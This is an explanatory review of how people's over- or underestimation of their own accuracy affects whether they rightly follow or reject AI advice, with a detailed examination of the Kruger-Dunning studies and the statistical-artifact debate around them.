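# How misjudging one's own accuracy leads people to ignore or follow AI advice wrongly

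## How a wrong view of one's own accuracy can lead to wrong use of AI advice

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. For example, a radiologist may read a scan with a program's finding beside it, and a bank employee may see a predicted risk of default before deciding whether to approve a loan. This keeps a human in control, and users hope that the person and the AI together will do better than either alone, but often they do not. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites many studies in which people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone.

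One possible reason people misuse AI advice is that they misjudge their own accuracy. When an AI's answer conflicts with theirs, they have to judge which is more likely to be right, which requires estimating both their own accuracy and the AI's. People who overestimate their own accuracy may reject better answers, while those who underestimate it may replace good answers with worse ones. If the Dunning-Kruger pattern holds, in which the lowest scorers on a test overestimate themselves the most, the people with the most to gain from advice would also be the most likely to reject it.

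### The standard experiment

In most experiments on this question, participants first answer alone, often with a confidence rating, then see the AI's answer and either keep or change their own. Psychologists call this setup a judge-advisor system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used it. The first answer records what the person would have done without help, so researchers can tell whether the person already agreed with the AI or deferred to it. They could not do this if participants saw the AI's answer from the start.

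In the standard experiment, people answer before they see the AI's advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) cites earlier work in which answering first made people less likely to follow AI too readily. The standard experiment may therefore understate how often people follow bad advice in ordinary use, where the AI's answer tends to come first. Most of the reviewed studies also recruited laypeople or online crowd workers, so they provide little evidence about professionals.

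Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right, and over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong. Researchers turn these ideas into numbers in several ways, and the choice matters. Take a participant who answers 20 four-option questions with advice from an AI that is right on 15. On 9 questions both are right at first, on 6 only the AI is right, on 3 only the participant is right, and on 2 they give different wrong answers. That makes 11 disagreements. The participant switches to the AI's answer on 2 of the 6 questions where only the AI is right and on 1 of the 3 where only the participant is right, and otherwise keeps the first answer. The table applies five measures from He and colleagues and, in its last two rows, the formulas of Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*

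| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's, out of all answers | 12 of 20 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer, out of all disagreements | 3 of 11 |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to a right AI answer, out of cases where only the AI was right | 2 of 6 |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept, out of cases where only the participant was right | 2 of 3 |
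| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final answers, out of all disagreements | 4 of 11 |
| Under-reliance | Wrong final answers, out of cases where the AI was right | 4 of 15 |
| Over-reliance | Wrong final answers, out of cases where the AI was wrong | 3 of 5 |

This participant followed wrong advice only once, but the formula gives an over-reliance of 3 in 5 because it also counts two errors that were the participant's own. The formula suited Ma and colleagues' two-option task, where a wrong final answer always matches the wrong advice. It fits a four-option task badly, where a wrong answer can differ from the advice. Raees and Papangelis found a similar problem across the field. When a person and an AI start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, some measures count the case as over-reliance and others exclude it.

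### Ways of being wrong about oneself

A self-estimate is how many answers a person says they got right, or how likely they say a given answer is to be right. Overestimation is a self-estimate above the person's real accuracy, and underestimation is one below it. When people rate each answer separately, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, calculate net confidence by subtracting accuracy from average confidence. A person who is 80% sure on average and right 65% of the time has a net confidence of +15 points.

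Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated person is right on 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence. Caplin and colleagues score calibration as the negative of the absolute value of net confidence, so the best score is zero. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this measure, so someone who is 20 points overconfident on half the questions and 20 points underconfident on the other half has a net confidence of zero. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by using expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, then average the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin. The same person would have an error of 20 points, provided the overconfident and underconfident answers fell into different bins.

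Ma and colleagues also label single answers, calling high confidence in a wrong answer overconfident and low confidence in a right one underconfident. These labels are crude. A perfectly calibrated person is right on six in ten of the answers they are 60% sure of, and if 60% counts as low confidence, all of those right answers are labelled underconfident.

Discrimination is the separate skill of being more confident in one's right answers than in one's wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) and much of the psychological literature call it metacognitive sensitivity. Someone who reports 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

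*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) divides overconfidence into three errors. A student who believes he got five quiz questions right, but got three, has overestimated his score. A student who thinks she came first when half the class beat her has overrated her rank. The third error is excessive certainty. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains, for example, the length of the Nile, such ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

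People can overestimate their score while underrating themselves relative to others, or do the reverse. Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 quizzes of ten questions each. On the hard quizzes, the students averaged 0.71 right answers and believed they had 1.50, but wrongly thought they had done worse than others. On the easy ones, they averaged 8.86 and believed they had 8.64, but overestimated how much better they had done than others. Moore and Healy attribute this to imperfect information. People combine a vague impression of how they did with what they expected beforehand, which pulls their estimates toward the expectation, and they know even less about how others did. Because the same student can overestimate their score on a hard quiz and underestimate it on an easy one, it is risky to treat either tendency as a fixed trait.

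When a person weighs their answer against that of an AI of known accuracy, their own score matters, not their rank among other people. Rank matters when the AI's accuracy is described relative to other people's. Caplin and colleagues, for instance, told participants that the AI was more accurate than the average person and less accurate than the best, which participants could use only if they had some idea of how they compared with others. Moore and Healy also warn that asking people to rate their confidence question by question makes it hard to separate overestimation from excessive certainty. This matters less here, because being too sure of an answer for either reason leads a person to keep it.

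### When to defer

A person who wants as many right answers as possible should take the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right than their own. Someone who tries to do this will take the AI's answer whenever they believe it is more likely to be right, so they will follow or ignore the advice wrongly when that belief is false.

Suppose the AI is right on 75% of questions and everyone knows it. Someone who is right on 60% but thinks they are right on 85% keeps every answer and scores 60%, 15 points less than if they had deferred to the AI. Someone who is right on 85% but thinks they are right on 65% always defers and scores 75%, 10 points less than if they had kept their own answers. But someone who is right on 60% and thinks they are right on 70% loses nothing, because their estimate is still below 75% and they defer.

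Misjudging one's own accuracy does harm only when it makes a person wrong about whether they or the AI is more accurate, so the harm from a given misjudgement depends on the AI. For example, a person who is right on 85% of questions but believes they are right on 65% would still be correct to defer to an AI that is right on 95%. Even if everyone deferred exactly when they believed the AI was more accurate, the size of their misjudgements might correlate only loosely with the accuracy they lose, and two experiments with AIs of different quality might reach different results.

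When a person and an AI give different answers, comparing their overall accuracies shows whose answer is more likely to be right, provided their errors are independent. If the person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, the probability that only the person is right is p(1 − q), and the probability that only the AI is right is q(1 − p). The first is larger exactly when p is larger than q. For example, if the person is right on 60% of questions and the AI on 75%, only the person is right on 15% of questions and only the AI on 30%.

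People seem to weigh their belief in their own accuracy against their belief in the AI's. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who were more confident in themselves delegated fewer tasks to the AI, even when the analysis controlled for how accurate they believed the AI to be. Their belief about the AI's accuracy had a larger effect than their self-confidence, and self-confidence before the first trial did not reliably predict delegation. Because the study measured confidence rather than manipulating it, the results are consistent with people weighing the two beliefs but do not prove that self-confidence drives the choice to delegate.

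People can also rely too little on AI when they judge their own accuracy correctly. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who switches to the AI's answer whenever confidence in their own falls below a cutoff. If relying on AI counts against the worker, the best cutoff is lower, and the worker knowingly keeps some answers that are less likely to be right than the AI's.

People also tend to favor their own opinion. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with advice from artificial advisers. In one of the two experiments, participants were told their own accuracy and the adviser's before each block. The advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so participants should have moved halfway toward the advice, but they moved only 35% of the way. With an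 adviser 20 points more accurate than they were, participants improved a good deal but still finished 4 points below the adviser's accuracy.

Zonca and colleagues also found that overconfident participants made poorer use of advice, as expected if misjudging one's own accuracy leads to wrong use of advice. But in the experiment where participants received the accuracy figures, average overconfidence was 16 points instead of 23, and their use of advice was no closer to the ideal overall. This comparison is between two separate experiments with fewer than 50 people each, but it is still a reason to doubt that correcting people's view of their own accuracy will be enough to correct their reliance on advice.

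### Why averages are not enough

In the examples so far, each person has one level of accuracy and one belief about it, so they keep all of their answers or none. Real people are surer of some answers than others, so they can do better by keeping the answers they are surer of and following the AI on the rest.

Suppose a person answers 60% of four-option questions correctly, an AI answers 75% correctly, and their errors are independent. If the person knows exactly which of their answers are wrong, they can keep the 60% that are right and take the AI's answer on the other 40%. The AI is right on three-quarters of those, which adds 30 percentage points and brings the person to 90%. (With only two options, they would not need the AI, because knowing that one answer is wrong tells them the other is right.) Someone with the same accuracy and an equally correct self-estimate, but no idea which answers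 are wrong, can do no better than follow the AI on every question and score 75%.

Most people presumably fall between these two cases. Suppose a person feels good about half of their answers and gets 90% of those right, but gets only 30% of the other half right. If they keep the first half and defer on the second to an AI that is right 75% of the time, their overall accuracy is 82.5%. If they think they get 80% of the second half right, they keep all their own answers and their accuracy falls to 60%. If they think they get 60% of it right, they are still far too optimistic, but they lose nothing because they still defer to the AI. The deferral rule applies to each group of answers separately.

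A person can follow the AI as often as they should and still do badly if they follow it on the wrong occasions. The person who knows their own errors takes the AI's answer in about seven disagreements out of ten. Someone who follows it equally often but picks the occasions at random gets about 71% right, which is worse than always following the AI. Guo and colleagues call the loss from picking the wrong occasions discrimination loss. They separate it from reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, by asking how well an ideal decision-maker would do at the same rate of following.

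Guo and colleagues also object to the usual definitions, which count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Someone who is right 60% of the time and cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones acts correctly by always following an AI that is right 75% of the time. Yet a quarter of their decisions accept wrong advice and so count as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues prefer a definition under which people over-rely only if they choose the AI's answer in disagreements more often than an ideal decision-maker would. The objection is sound, though most experiments still measure over-reliance by outcomes.

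People's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones varies with the task and can be slight. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026) reports this ability as meta-d′, a statistic that is zero when confidence carries no information about which answers are right. The average was 0.13 among people with AI guidance and 0.09 among those with human guidance. The all-or-nothing examples are roughly accurate for people like these.

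### Two hypotheses and what would test them

The rule leads to two hypotheses. Compared with equally able people who judge their accuracy correctly, people who overestimate it will reject right AI advice more often, and people who underestimate it will accept wrong AI advice more often. Correlations that seem to support these hypotheses are easy to find, but they don't show that the self-estimate is the cause. To show that, researchers have to measure people's accuracy without AI on separate items, ask for self-estimates before showing any advice, and randomly assign participants to conditions that change those estimates.

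Measuring people's self-assessment and their reliance on AI with the same questions can make the two seem related when they are not. Suppose two equally able people answer six questions, each guess that they got four right, and never change an answer after seeing the AI's advice. One has bad luck and gets two right, while the other gets five. The unlucky one is therefore counted as an overestimator and the lucky one as an underestimator. If the AI is right on four of the six, independently of them, the unlucky person will on average be wrong on about 67% of the questions the AI got right, and the lucky one on about 17%. Overestimation then appears to go with under-reliance, although both people held the same belief and treated the advice the same way. Caplin and colleagues guard against this by measuring accuracy and confidence on one set of images and the benefit of AI help on another.

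The timing of the self-estimate matters because advice can change it. A person who sees an AI disagree with half their answers may start to doubt them. After each batch of six questions, He et al. asked participants how many they had got right after receiving AI advice. This estimate of aided accuracy depends partly on how much advice the person took, so reliance could affect the self-estimate as easily as the other way around.

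Even accurate measurements don't by themselves show that confidence affects reliance on AI, because confident people may also differ from unconfident ones in how much they know, how hard they try or what they think of machines. Testing this requires raising or lowering people's estimates of their own accuracy in a randomly chosen group and measuring how their reliance changes. Caplin and colleagues assign AI help at random, which shows what the help achieves, but they don't randomly assign people's calibration. Ma and colleagues come closer, because they tried to correct some participants' confidence and compared them with others whose confidence they left alone. Such a correction should change nothing else, which is hard to arrange. Feedback that explains the right answers also teaches the task, and feedback that includes the AI's mistakes changes what people think of the AI.

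## The 1999 Kruger and Dunning experiments and the charge of statistical artifact

The belief that the least able people overrate themselves the most comes largely from four studies of Cornell University students. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested the students, asked them how well they had done, and compared their answers with their results. Low scorers overestimated themselves by far the most. They concluded that these students lacked the skill to see their own errors. Critics replied that a statistical artifact would produce much the same result.

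The dispute affects how best to help people use advice well. If low scorers cannot see their errors, they may have to learn a task before they can tell which advice to take. If they merely guess their scores too close to a typical value, telling them their actual scores might be enough.

### The tests and the self-ratings

In the first study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and Kruger and Dunning scored them by how closely their ratings tracked those of professional comedians. The students then rated their own ability to recognize what is funny on a percentile scale, where 50 meant average among Cornell students and 99 meant the very top. The average answer was 66. On average, the 16 students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 58th, while students in the top quarter rated themselves too low.

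Because people can disagree about what is funny, the other three studies used questions with definite answers. One had 20 logic questions from a guide to the law school admission test, and another had 20 grammar questions from a guide to a teachers' exam. The last had ten card puzzles known as Wason selection tasks. Each puzzle shows four cards and gives a rule, and the student has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. If the cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other, the answer is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule.

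After these tests the students estimated their percentile in the general ability, their percentile on the test, and how many questions they had answered correctly. The table gives the averages for the last two.

| | Logic | Grammar | Card puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 45 | 84 | 140 |
| Bottom quarter: real percentile | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| Bottom quarter: estimated percentile | 62 | 61 | 53 |
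| Bottom quarter: real score | 9.6 of 20 | 9.2 of 20 | 0.3 of 10 |
| Bottom quarter: estimated score | 14.2 | 12.9 | 5.5 |
| Top quarter: real percentile | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Top quarter: estimated percentile | 68 | 70 | 79 |
| Top quarter: real score | 16.9 of 20 | 16.4 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Top quarter: estimated score | 14.0 | 16.9 | just under 9 |

On every test, low scorers gave themselves a lower percentile than the top quarter gave themselves, but the difference was much smaller than the actual gap between the two groups. Popular accounts sometimes say, incorrectly, that low scorers thought they were better than high scorers.

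The errors on the logic test look smaller in scores than in ranks. Students guessed they had scored 13.3 out of 20 on average and actually scored 12.9, so as a group they hardly overestimated. Eric Gaze, who teaches mathematics at Bowdoin College, points out in Scientific American that the bottom and top quarters both guessed about 14. The bottom quarter therefore overestimated their scores by about 20 percentage points and the top quarter underestimated theirs by about 15, which Gaze considers not terrible. The errors on the card puzzles are harder to excuse, since students who had solved almost none of them believed they had solved more than half.

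Other researchers have found the pattern outside the Cornell classroom. Krajc and Ortmann (2008), in *Are the Unskilled Really That Unaware?*, list replications with clerks, medical laboratory technicians and medical students.

### The claim that unskilled people cannot see their errors

Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same knowledge to recognize a right answer as to produce one. Someone who does not know a grammar rule will break it and then see nothing wrong when checking the sentence. Since people generally give the answer they think best, those who cannot spot their errors will assume they have done well.

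In the Dunning-Kruger pattern, low scorers on average overestimate themselves a lot, while high scorers overestimate a little or underestimate. This could happen even if everyone were equally poor at judging themselves. The Dunning-Kruger explanation adds the much stronger claim that low scorers are worse at judging themselves because they lack skill.

Kruger and Dunning set limits on their explanation. A golfer can know what a good drive looks like and still hit a bad one, so people can be bad at golf and recognize it. People also need to know enough to think they might have the answer, so hardly anyone overestimates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs.

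To test whether low scorers also misjudge other people's work, Kruger and Dunning invited the bottom and top quarters of the grammar study back after four to six weeks. Each of these 36 students graded five classmates' tests. The grades that top-quarter students gave correlated with the real scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the bottom quarter. The students then reviewed their own tests and estimated their results again. The top quarter raised their estimated rank, while the bottom quarter made no significant change. Kruger and Dunning inferred that high scorers had been wrong mainly about other people, whom they had assumed to be as good as themselves. This fits the table, where the top quarter in grammar underestimated its rank but not its score.

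The card-puzzle study also changed people's skill. After the students finished the puzzles and estimated their results, 70 of them, chosen at random, studied a short packet on how to solve such problems. The other 70 spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. All the students then reviewed their own tests, marked each answer right or wrong, and estimated their results again.

In the bottom quarter, the 19 students who received training correctly judged an average of 9.3 of their ten answers as right or wrong, compared with 3.5 for the 18 who did not. The trained students lowered their estimated score from 5.3 to 1.0 and their estimated percentile from 51 to 32. The untrained students raised their estimated score from 5.8 to 6.3 and left their estimated percentile at 55.

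The training experiment is the best evidence in the paper. Students finished the tests before the training began, and the training was assigned at random, so regression to the mean cannot account for the difference between the groups. But the packet taught students how to solve these same puzzles, which let them check their old answers almost as if they had the answer key. The experiment shows that people who learn the solution can find their errors, but not that differences in this ability produce the usual pattern on tests where nobody receives training. The puzzles also favored this result, because the bottom quarter of students had got nearly all of them wrong and could discover all those errors from one lesson.

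Kruger and Dunning also found that, among untrained students with the same test score, those who were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones overestimated themselves more. This correlation is weak evidence that low skill leads to overestimation through poor insight, because one measure nearly determines the other. A student who solved no puzzles but marks six as solved, for example, has both misjudged six answers and overestimated the score by six.

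### How the pattern can arise without special blindness

Suppose that people at every level of skill follow the same rule when they rate themselves:

expected self-rated percentile = 65 + 0.3 × (actual percentile − 50)

Individual self-ratings scatter around this value by the same amount for skilled and unskilled people. The 65 means that an exactly average person expects to be at the 65th percentile. The 0.3 means that when two people are really 10 percentile points apart, their self-ratings differ by 3 points on average.

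The bottom quarter of a group runs from the 0th to the 25th percentile, so its average is 12.5, which is 37.5 below the middle. Multiplying 37.5 by 0.3 gives 11.25, and taking that from 65 leaves a self-rating of about 54. The top quarter has an average percentile of 87.5 and by the same steps rates itself at about 76. In the card-puzzle study the real figures were 53 and 79. (In logic and grammar, self-ratings rose even more slowly with real rank, by only about 1 point in 10.)

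In this example, low scorers' self-ratings track real differences in skill exactly as closely as high scorers' do. Yet the bottom quarter overestimates itself by about 41 points, and the top quarter underestimates itself by about 11.

Kruger and Dunning had foreseen part of this objection. They accepted that regression to the mean virtually guarantees some overestimation in the bottom quarter, but argued that regression alone would make the top quarter underestimate itself by the same amount. In their data, the bottom quarter's error was nearly four times the top quarter's. The rule gives almost the same ratio, 41 to 11, because it combines regression with a general tendency to rate oneself highly. The example shows only that the averages for the four quarters are no evidence against such a rule, not that people follow it, since anyone can choose 65 and 0.3 to fit the results.

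Four things contribute to the result, and they differ in how much they say about people.

Regression to the mean explains why the multiplier is below 1. People selected for an extreme value on one measure tend to be less extreme on any other measure that is imperfectly related to it. Yarkoni (2010), in *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn't*, gives the example of drug trials for depression. Patients on a placebo also tend to get better, because those who enter a trial at a bad time would often have improved anyway.

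In self-assessment, regression to the mean can come from luck on the test or from weak self-knowledge. On the logic test, the average score was 12.9 and the bottom quarter averaged 9.6. Suppose 70% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between students and the rest was luck. On a fresh test, the bottom quarter would average about 10.6, only 70% as far below the overall average. If these students knew their own ability perfectly, they would estimate 10.6 and seem to overestimate by one question. They actually overestimated by 4.6 questions, so this much luck would explain about a fifth of the error. The rest would have to come from students not knowing how good they were and guessing near what they thought was typical, which is how Moore and Healy explain misjudged quiz scores.

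The rule starts from 65 instead of 50 because of the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above the average person. This effect raises all self-ratings, which makes low scorers' overestimates larger and high scorers' underestimates smaller. Without it, the two quarters in the example would be wrong by the same amount. On the logic test, the errors were closer to equal when students estimated their scores, which they overestimated little on average, than when they estimated their ranks. For scores, the bottom quarter's estimates were 4.6 questions too high and the top quarter's were 2.9 too low. For ranks, the bottom quarter's were 50 points too high and the top quarter's were 18 too low.

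The limits of the scale would also bias guesses near either end toward the center, even if guesses in the middle were as likely to be too high as too low. A student at the 5th percentile can underestimate their rank by at most 5 points but overestimate it by more than 90. In the card-puzzle study, everyone in the top quarter had a perfect score, so any error in guessing it had to be an underestimate.

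The last contribution is the shared-score problem. Researchers calculate overestimation as the estimate minus the score, then compare it with the score. The score is therefore on both sides of the comparison. In the example, the average gap between self-rating and reality works out as

expected overestimation = 15 − 0.7 × (actual percentile − 50)

so it falls by 7 points for every 10 points of real rank and reaches zero near the 71st percentile. If self-ratings had nothing to do with real rank but varied equally widely, overestimation would still have a correlation of −0.71 with rank. Luck on the test makes this worse.

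McIntosh and Della Sala call this "double dipping" in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (British Psychological Society). The blog Economics from the Top Down (2022) calls it autocorrelation, though statisticians usually use that word for the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. The blog goes too far in concluding that the effect has nothing to do with human psychology. If everyone knew their own score exactly, subtracting it from their estimate would always give zero, and there would be no pattern. Apart from luck on the test, low scorers appear to overestimate for a psychological reason, which is that people's estimates rise less than their scores do from low scorers to high scorers.

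How researchers sort people also affects what they find. In *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression to the mean?* (2021), the statistician Andrew Gelman recommends judging predictions by the real results for each predicted value, not by the predicted values for each real result. If self-ratings were pure guesswork, sorting people by score would show that the bottom quarter overestimated itself, but sorting the same people by self-rating would show that those who rated themselves lowest had average scores, and so had underestimated themselves.

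### The papers that made the case

Krueger and Mueller (2002) published an early critique, *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (Joachim Krueger is not the Justin Kruger of the original studies.) They repeated the research and found the same lopsided errors, but no sign that differences in insight accounted for them. To deal with regression, they measured skill with one set of test results and overestimation with another, so that luck on one could not distort the other. When they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average effect, low and high scorers' errors were no longer lopsided. High scorers were more likely than low scorers to make the mistake of ignoring their own estimates of how others had done when they judged their own rank. Kruger and Dunning disputed the analysis in a reply the same year.

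Krajc and Ortmann based their objection on who goes to Cornell. They assumed that many of the students were bunched toward the lower end of the group's range of ability. A small difference in ability there would mean a large difference in rank, so those students would find it harder to work out where they stood, even if they were no worse than the others at judging themselves.

In *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It*, Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) used 12 tasks of varying difficulty across three studies. If the worst performers lack insight, they should misjudge their rank more than the best performers whether a task is easy or hard. On moderately difficult tasks, the two groups judged their rank about equally well, and on harder tasks the best performers judged theirs less accurately than the worst.

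The rule above predicts this if difficulty changes only the average self-rating. In the table, the multiplier stays at 0.3 throughout. As in Moore and Healy's quizzes, people rank themselves lower on harder tasks. Kruger reported this in a separate 1999 paper. *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, a later replication, describes his explanation that people think about how easy or hard they find a task and forget that others find it much the same.

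| Average self-rating | Bottom quarter's self-rating (really 12.5) | Error | Top quarter's self-rating (really 87.5) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 54 | +41 | 76 | −11 |
| 50 | 39 | +26 | 61 | −26 |
| 35 | 24 | +11 | 46 | −41 |

On a hard enough task, the most skilled people look the most mistaken about their rank, even though no one's insight into their own ability has changed. This reversal is the most persuasive evidence for the statistical account of ranks, because that account predicts it and the Dunning-Kruger explanation does not. It is less informative about people's estimates of their own scores, which Moore and Healy found were too high on hard quizzes. Those estimates matter most when a person compares their own answer with an AI's.

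Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues (2017), in *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations*, simulated 1,154 people, the same number as in their real data, and gave each one a random score and an unrelated random self-rating. When they sorted these simulated people by score and split them into quarters, the low scorers overestimated themselves and the high scorers underestimated themselves. If both numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the average self-rating in every quarter is about 50, which is about 37 points too high for the bottom quarter and about 37 too low for the top.

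Patrick McKnight, a psychologist at George Mason University who had been teaching the Dunning-Kruger effect, reproduced the simulation's result in other software and decided that the effect was an artifact, according to an article from McGill University. Ackerman, Beier and Bowen had published a similar simulation in 2002. But these simulations are limited evidence that the effect is an artifact. Unlike most of the real data, random numbers produce equally large errors among the highest and lowest scorers, and self-ratings that do not rise with skill at all. And people whose self-ratings were random would have no self-knowledge, so the low scorers among them really would overestimate themselves.

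The self-ratings of Nuhfer and colleagues' real participants were much more accurate than random ratings. The participants, who ranged from first-year students to professors, each rated their ability to answer 25 questions about scientific reasoning and then took the test. The average rating was 74.8% and the average score was 73.6%, and ratings and scores had a correlation of 0.60. Nuhfer and colleagues compared participants by academic rank to avoid sorting them by score. First- and second-year students overestimated by 2.1 percentage points on average, and professors underestimated by 2.4. Professors' errors also varied less.

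Sorting by academic rank avoids the shared-score problem, but it is a weak test of the explanation. Some beginners are very good at scientific reasoning, and more than a third of the bottom quarter were advanced students, so averaging by rank hides part of the difference between strong and weak performers. An average error near zero is also not a sign of insight, because Nuhfer and colleagues got the same result when they grouped their random numbers by academic rank. The correlation of 0.60 is better evidence that people know something about their own ability.

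Nuhfer and colleagues also concluded that only about 5% of people deserve to be called unskilled and unaware of it. That is the share of all participants who overestimated their score by more than 30 points, which nobody who scored above 70% could do. If all of these people were in the bottom quarter, they would make up about a fifth of it. Gaze, one of Nuhfer's co-authors, writes in Social Science Space that nearly 80% of unskilled students were fairly good at estimating their ability and 3.9% underestimated it significantly. That leaves about one in six who significantly overestimated it.

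Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for effects that the simple rule would not produce. If low scorers have less insight, their self-ratings should scatter more widely around the trend, and the trend should be flatter at the bottom than at the top. They tested for both patterns in 929 members of the public, who rated their own intelligence and took a test of abstract reasoning. They found little sign of either and concluded that people mispredicted their intelligence to the same degree at every level. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, disputes that conclusion. Even if it is right, people may judge a broad trait like intelligence differently from their answers on a test they have just taken.

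### Why low scorers' overestimation still matters

Most of these critics deny that low scorers have a special lack of insight, but accept that they overestimate how well they will do. Gelman argues that this overestimation is worth knowing about even if regression to the mean produces the whole pattern, because "it's still happening".

A reader of Gelman's post objected that some of the low scorers' overestimation may not be real, because if people land in the bottom quarter partly through bad luck, their scores understate their ability. The objection is correct about luck. But a person who guesses too high because they guess near the average still has a false belief, and will act on it the same way as someone who can't see their own errors.

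On the logic test, students in the bottom quarter got 48% of the questions right but thought they had got 71%. Allowing for luck as before, their real ability was perhaps 53%. Suppose they take another such test with advice from an AI they know is right on 60% of the questions, and they decide once for the whole test whose answers to use. Because they expect to do better than the AI, they will keep their own answers and score about 53%, 7 points less than if they had followed it.

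## Tests that try to separate poor self-insight from statistical artifact

Low scorers may overestimate themselves because they had bad luck on the test, because they guess near a typical score like everyone else, or because they are especially bad at seeing their own errors. All three explanations predict similar averages when people are sorted into quarters by score, so researchers have looked for results that the explanations predict differently.

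| What researchers examine | If luck explains the pattern | If everyone guesses near a typical score | If low scorers are worse at seeing their errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation, with skill measured on a separate test | Unrelated to skill | Falls as skill rises | Falls as skill rises |
| Self-estimates plotted against scores | Straight line, even scatter | Straight line, even scatter | Flatter or more scattered among low scorers |
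| Confidence in each answer | Low scorers tell right answers from wrong ones as well as others do | Low scorers tell them apart as well as others do | Low scorers tell them apart less well |

A separate test can therefore rule out luck as the whole explanation, but it cannot decide between the other two.

### Measuring skill twice

Krueger and Mueller (2002) used separate tests to remove the effect of luck and then found little sign of the Dunning-Kruger pattern. In *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017) suggest that Krueger and Mueller's measure of skill was too noisy to show a relation between skill and overestimation even if one existed. Scores on the difficult test had a correlation of only 0.17 with scores on a retest.

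Using a single test instead brings back the shared-score problem. In an example from Feld and colleagues, half the variation in scores is luck and skill has nothing to do with overconfidence, yet each extra point of score goes with half a point less overestimation. To remove this effect, they use a second measure of skill as what economists call an instrument:

corrected slope = covariance of overestimation and the second measure ÷ covariance of the score and the second measure

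Luck on the first test drops out of both covariances, provided it is unrelated to the second measure. Unlike Krueger and Mueller's method, this method also allows for luck in the second measure, as long as that luck does not affect how confident people are.

Feld and colleagues applied the method to 67 economics students in Maastricht, who predicted an exam grade on a scale from 0 to 10 four weeks ahead. Students whose predictions were within a quarter of a point of their grade entered a draw for a €20 voucher. The second measure was each student's average grade from the first year. Each extra grade point was associated with 0.77 points less overestimation before the correction and 0.60 points less after it, so luck on the exam had produced about a fifth of the apparent relation.

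A slope of −0.60 also means that students' predictions rose by only 0.40 points for each extra point of real skill. The same pattern would appear if students at all skill levels tended to guess near a typical grade, so the result does not show that weak students had less insight into their own skill than others.

*Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), co-written by Kruger and Dunning, corrected for luck in a different way. Right after a psychology exam marked out of 40, 124 students estimated their scores. The bottom quarter averaged 22.2 and guessed 30.4, while the top quarter averaged 34.8 and guessed 32.9. The students took a second exam five weeks later, and their scores on the two exams correlated at 0.50. Ehrlinger and colleagues divided the slope linking estimates to scores by 0.50, which doubled it. On the fitted line, the bottom quarter's error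 fell only from 8.4 points to 7.2, and the top quarter's fell from 1.7 to 0.2.

Feld and colleagues object that dividing the slope of *overestimation* by the test's reliability exaggerates the pattern. They are right about that calculation, but Ehrlinger and colleagues describe dividing the slope of the *estimates*, which weakens the pattern, as a correction for measurement error should.

A better reason for caution is that 7.2 points is the expected error of a student whose real ability is 22.2, and students who scored 22.2 may have higher real ability. If half the variation in scores was luck, their average on a fresh exam would move halfway toward the class average of 28.5, to about 25. They guessed 30.4, about 5 points above that, so luck could explain about 3 of the 8 points by which they overestimated their scores.

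Luck matters less when the measure of skill is more reliable. Ehrlinger and colleagues also studied a debating tournament where nobody learned the results until after all six preliminary rounds. Debaters in the bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their debates but had actually won 22%. The judges' scores were much more consistent than the exam scores, with a reliability of 0.85. Correcting for luck reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate of their judges' scores only from 2.0 points to 1.9.

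### Do low scorers know and not admit it?

People who do badly might roughly know how they did but report a more flattering estimate. If so, paying for accuracy should reduce their overestimates. Ehrlinger and colleagues gave 57 students 20 logic questions and offered some of them $100 for stating exactly how many they had got right. Nobody won the $100, and the offer did not make low scorers' estimates more accurate. In another experiment, students who expected to explain their answers to a professor became slightly more confident, if anything.

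These results are evidence against the idea that people deliberately misreport how well they think they did. They do not distinguish poor self-insight from guessing, since a person who has only a vague idea of their score cannot estimate it more precisely when paid to do so.

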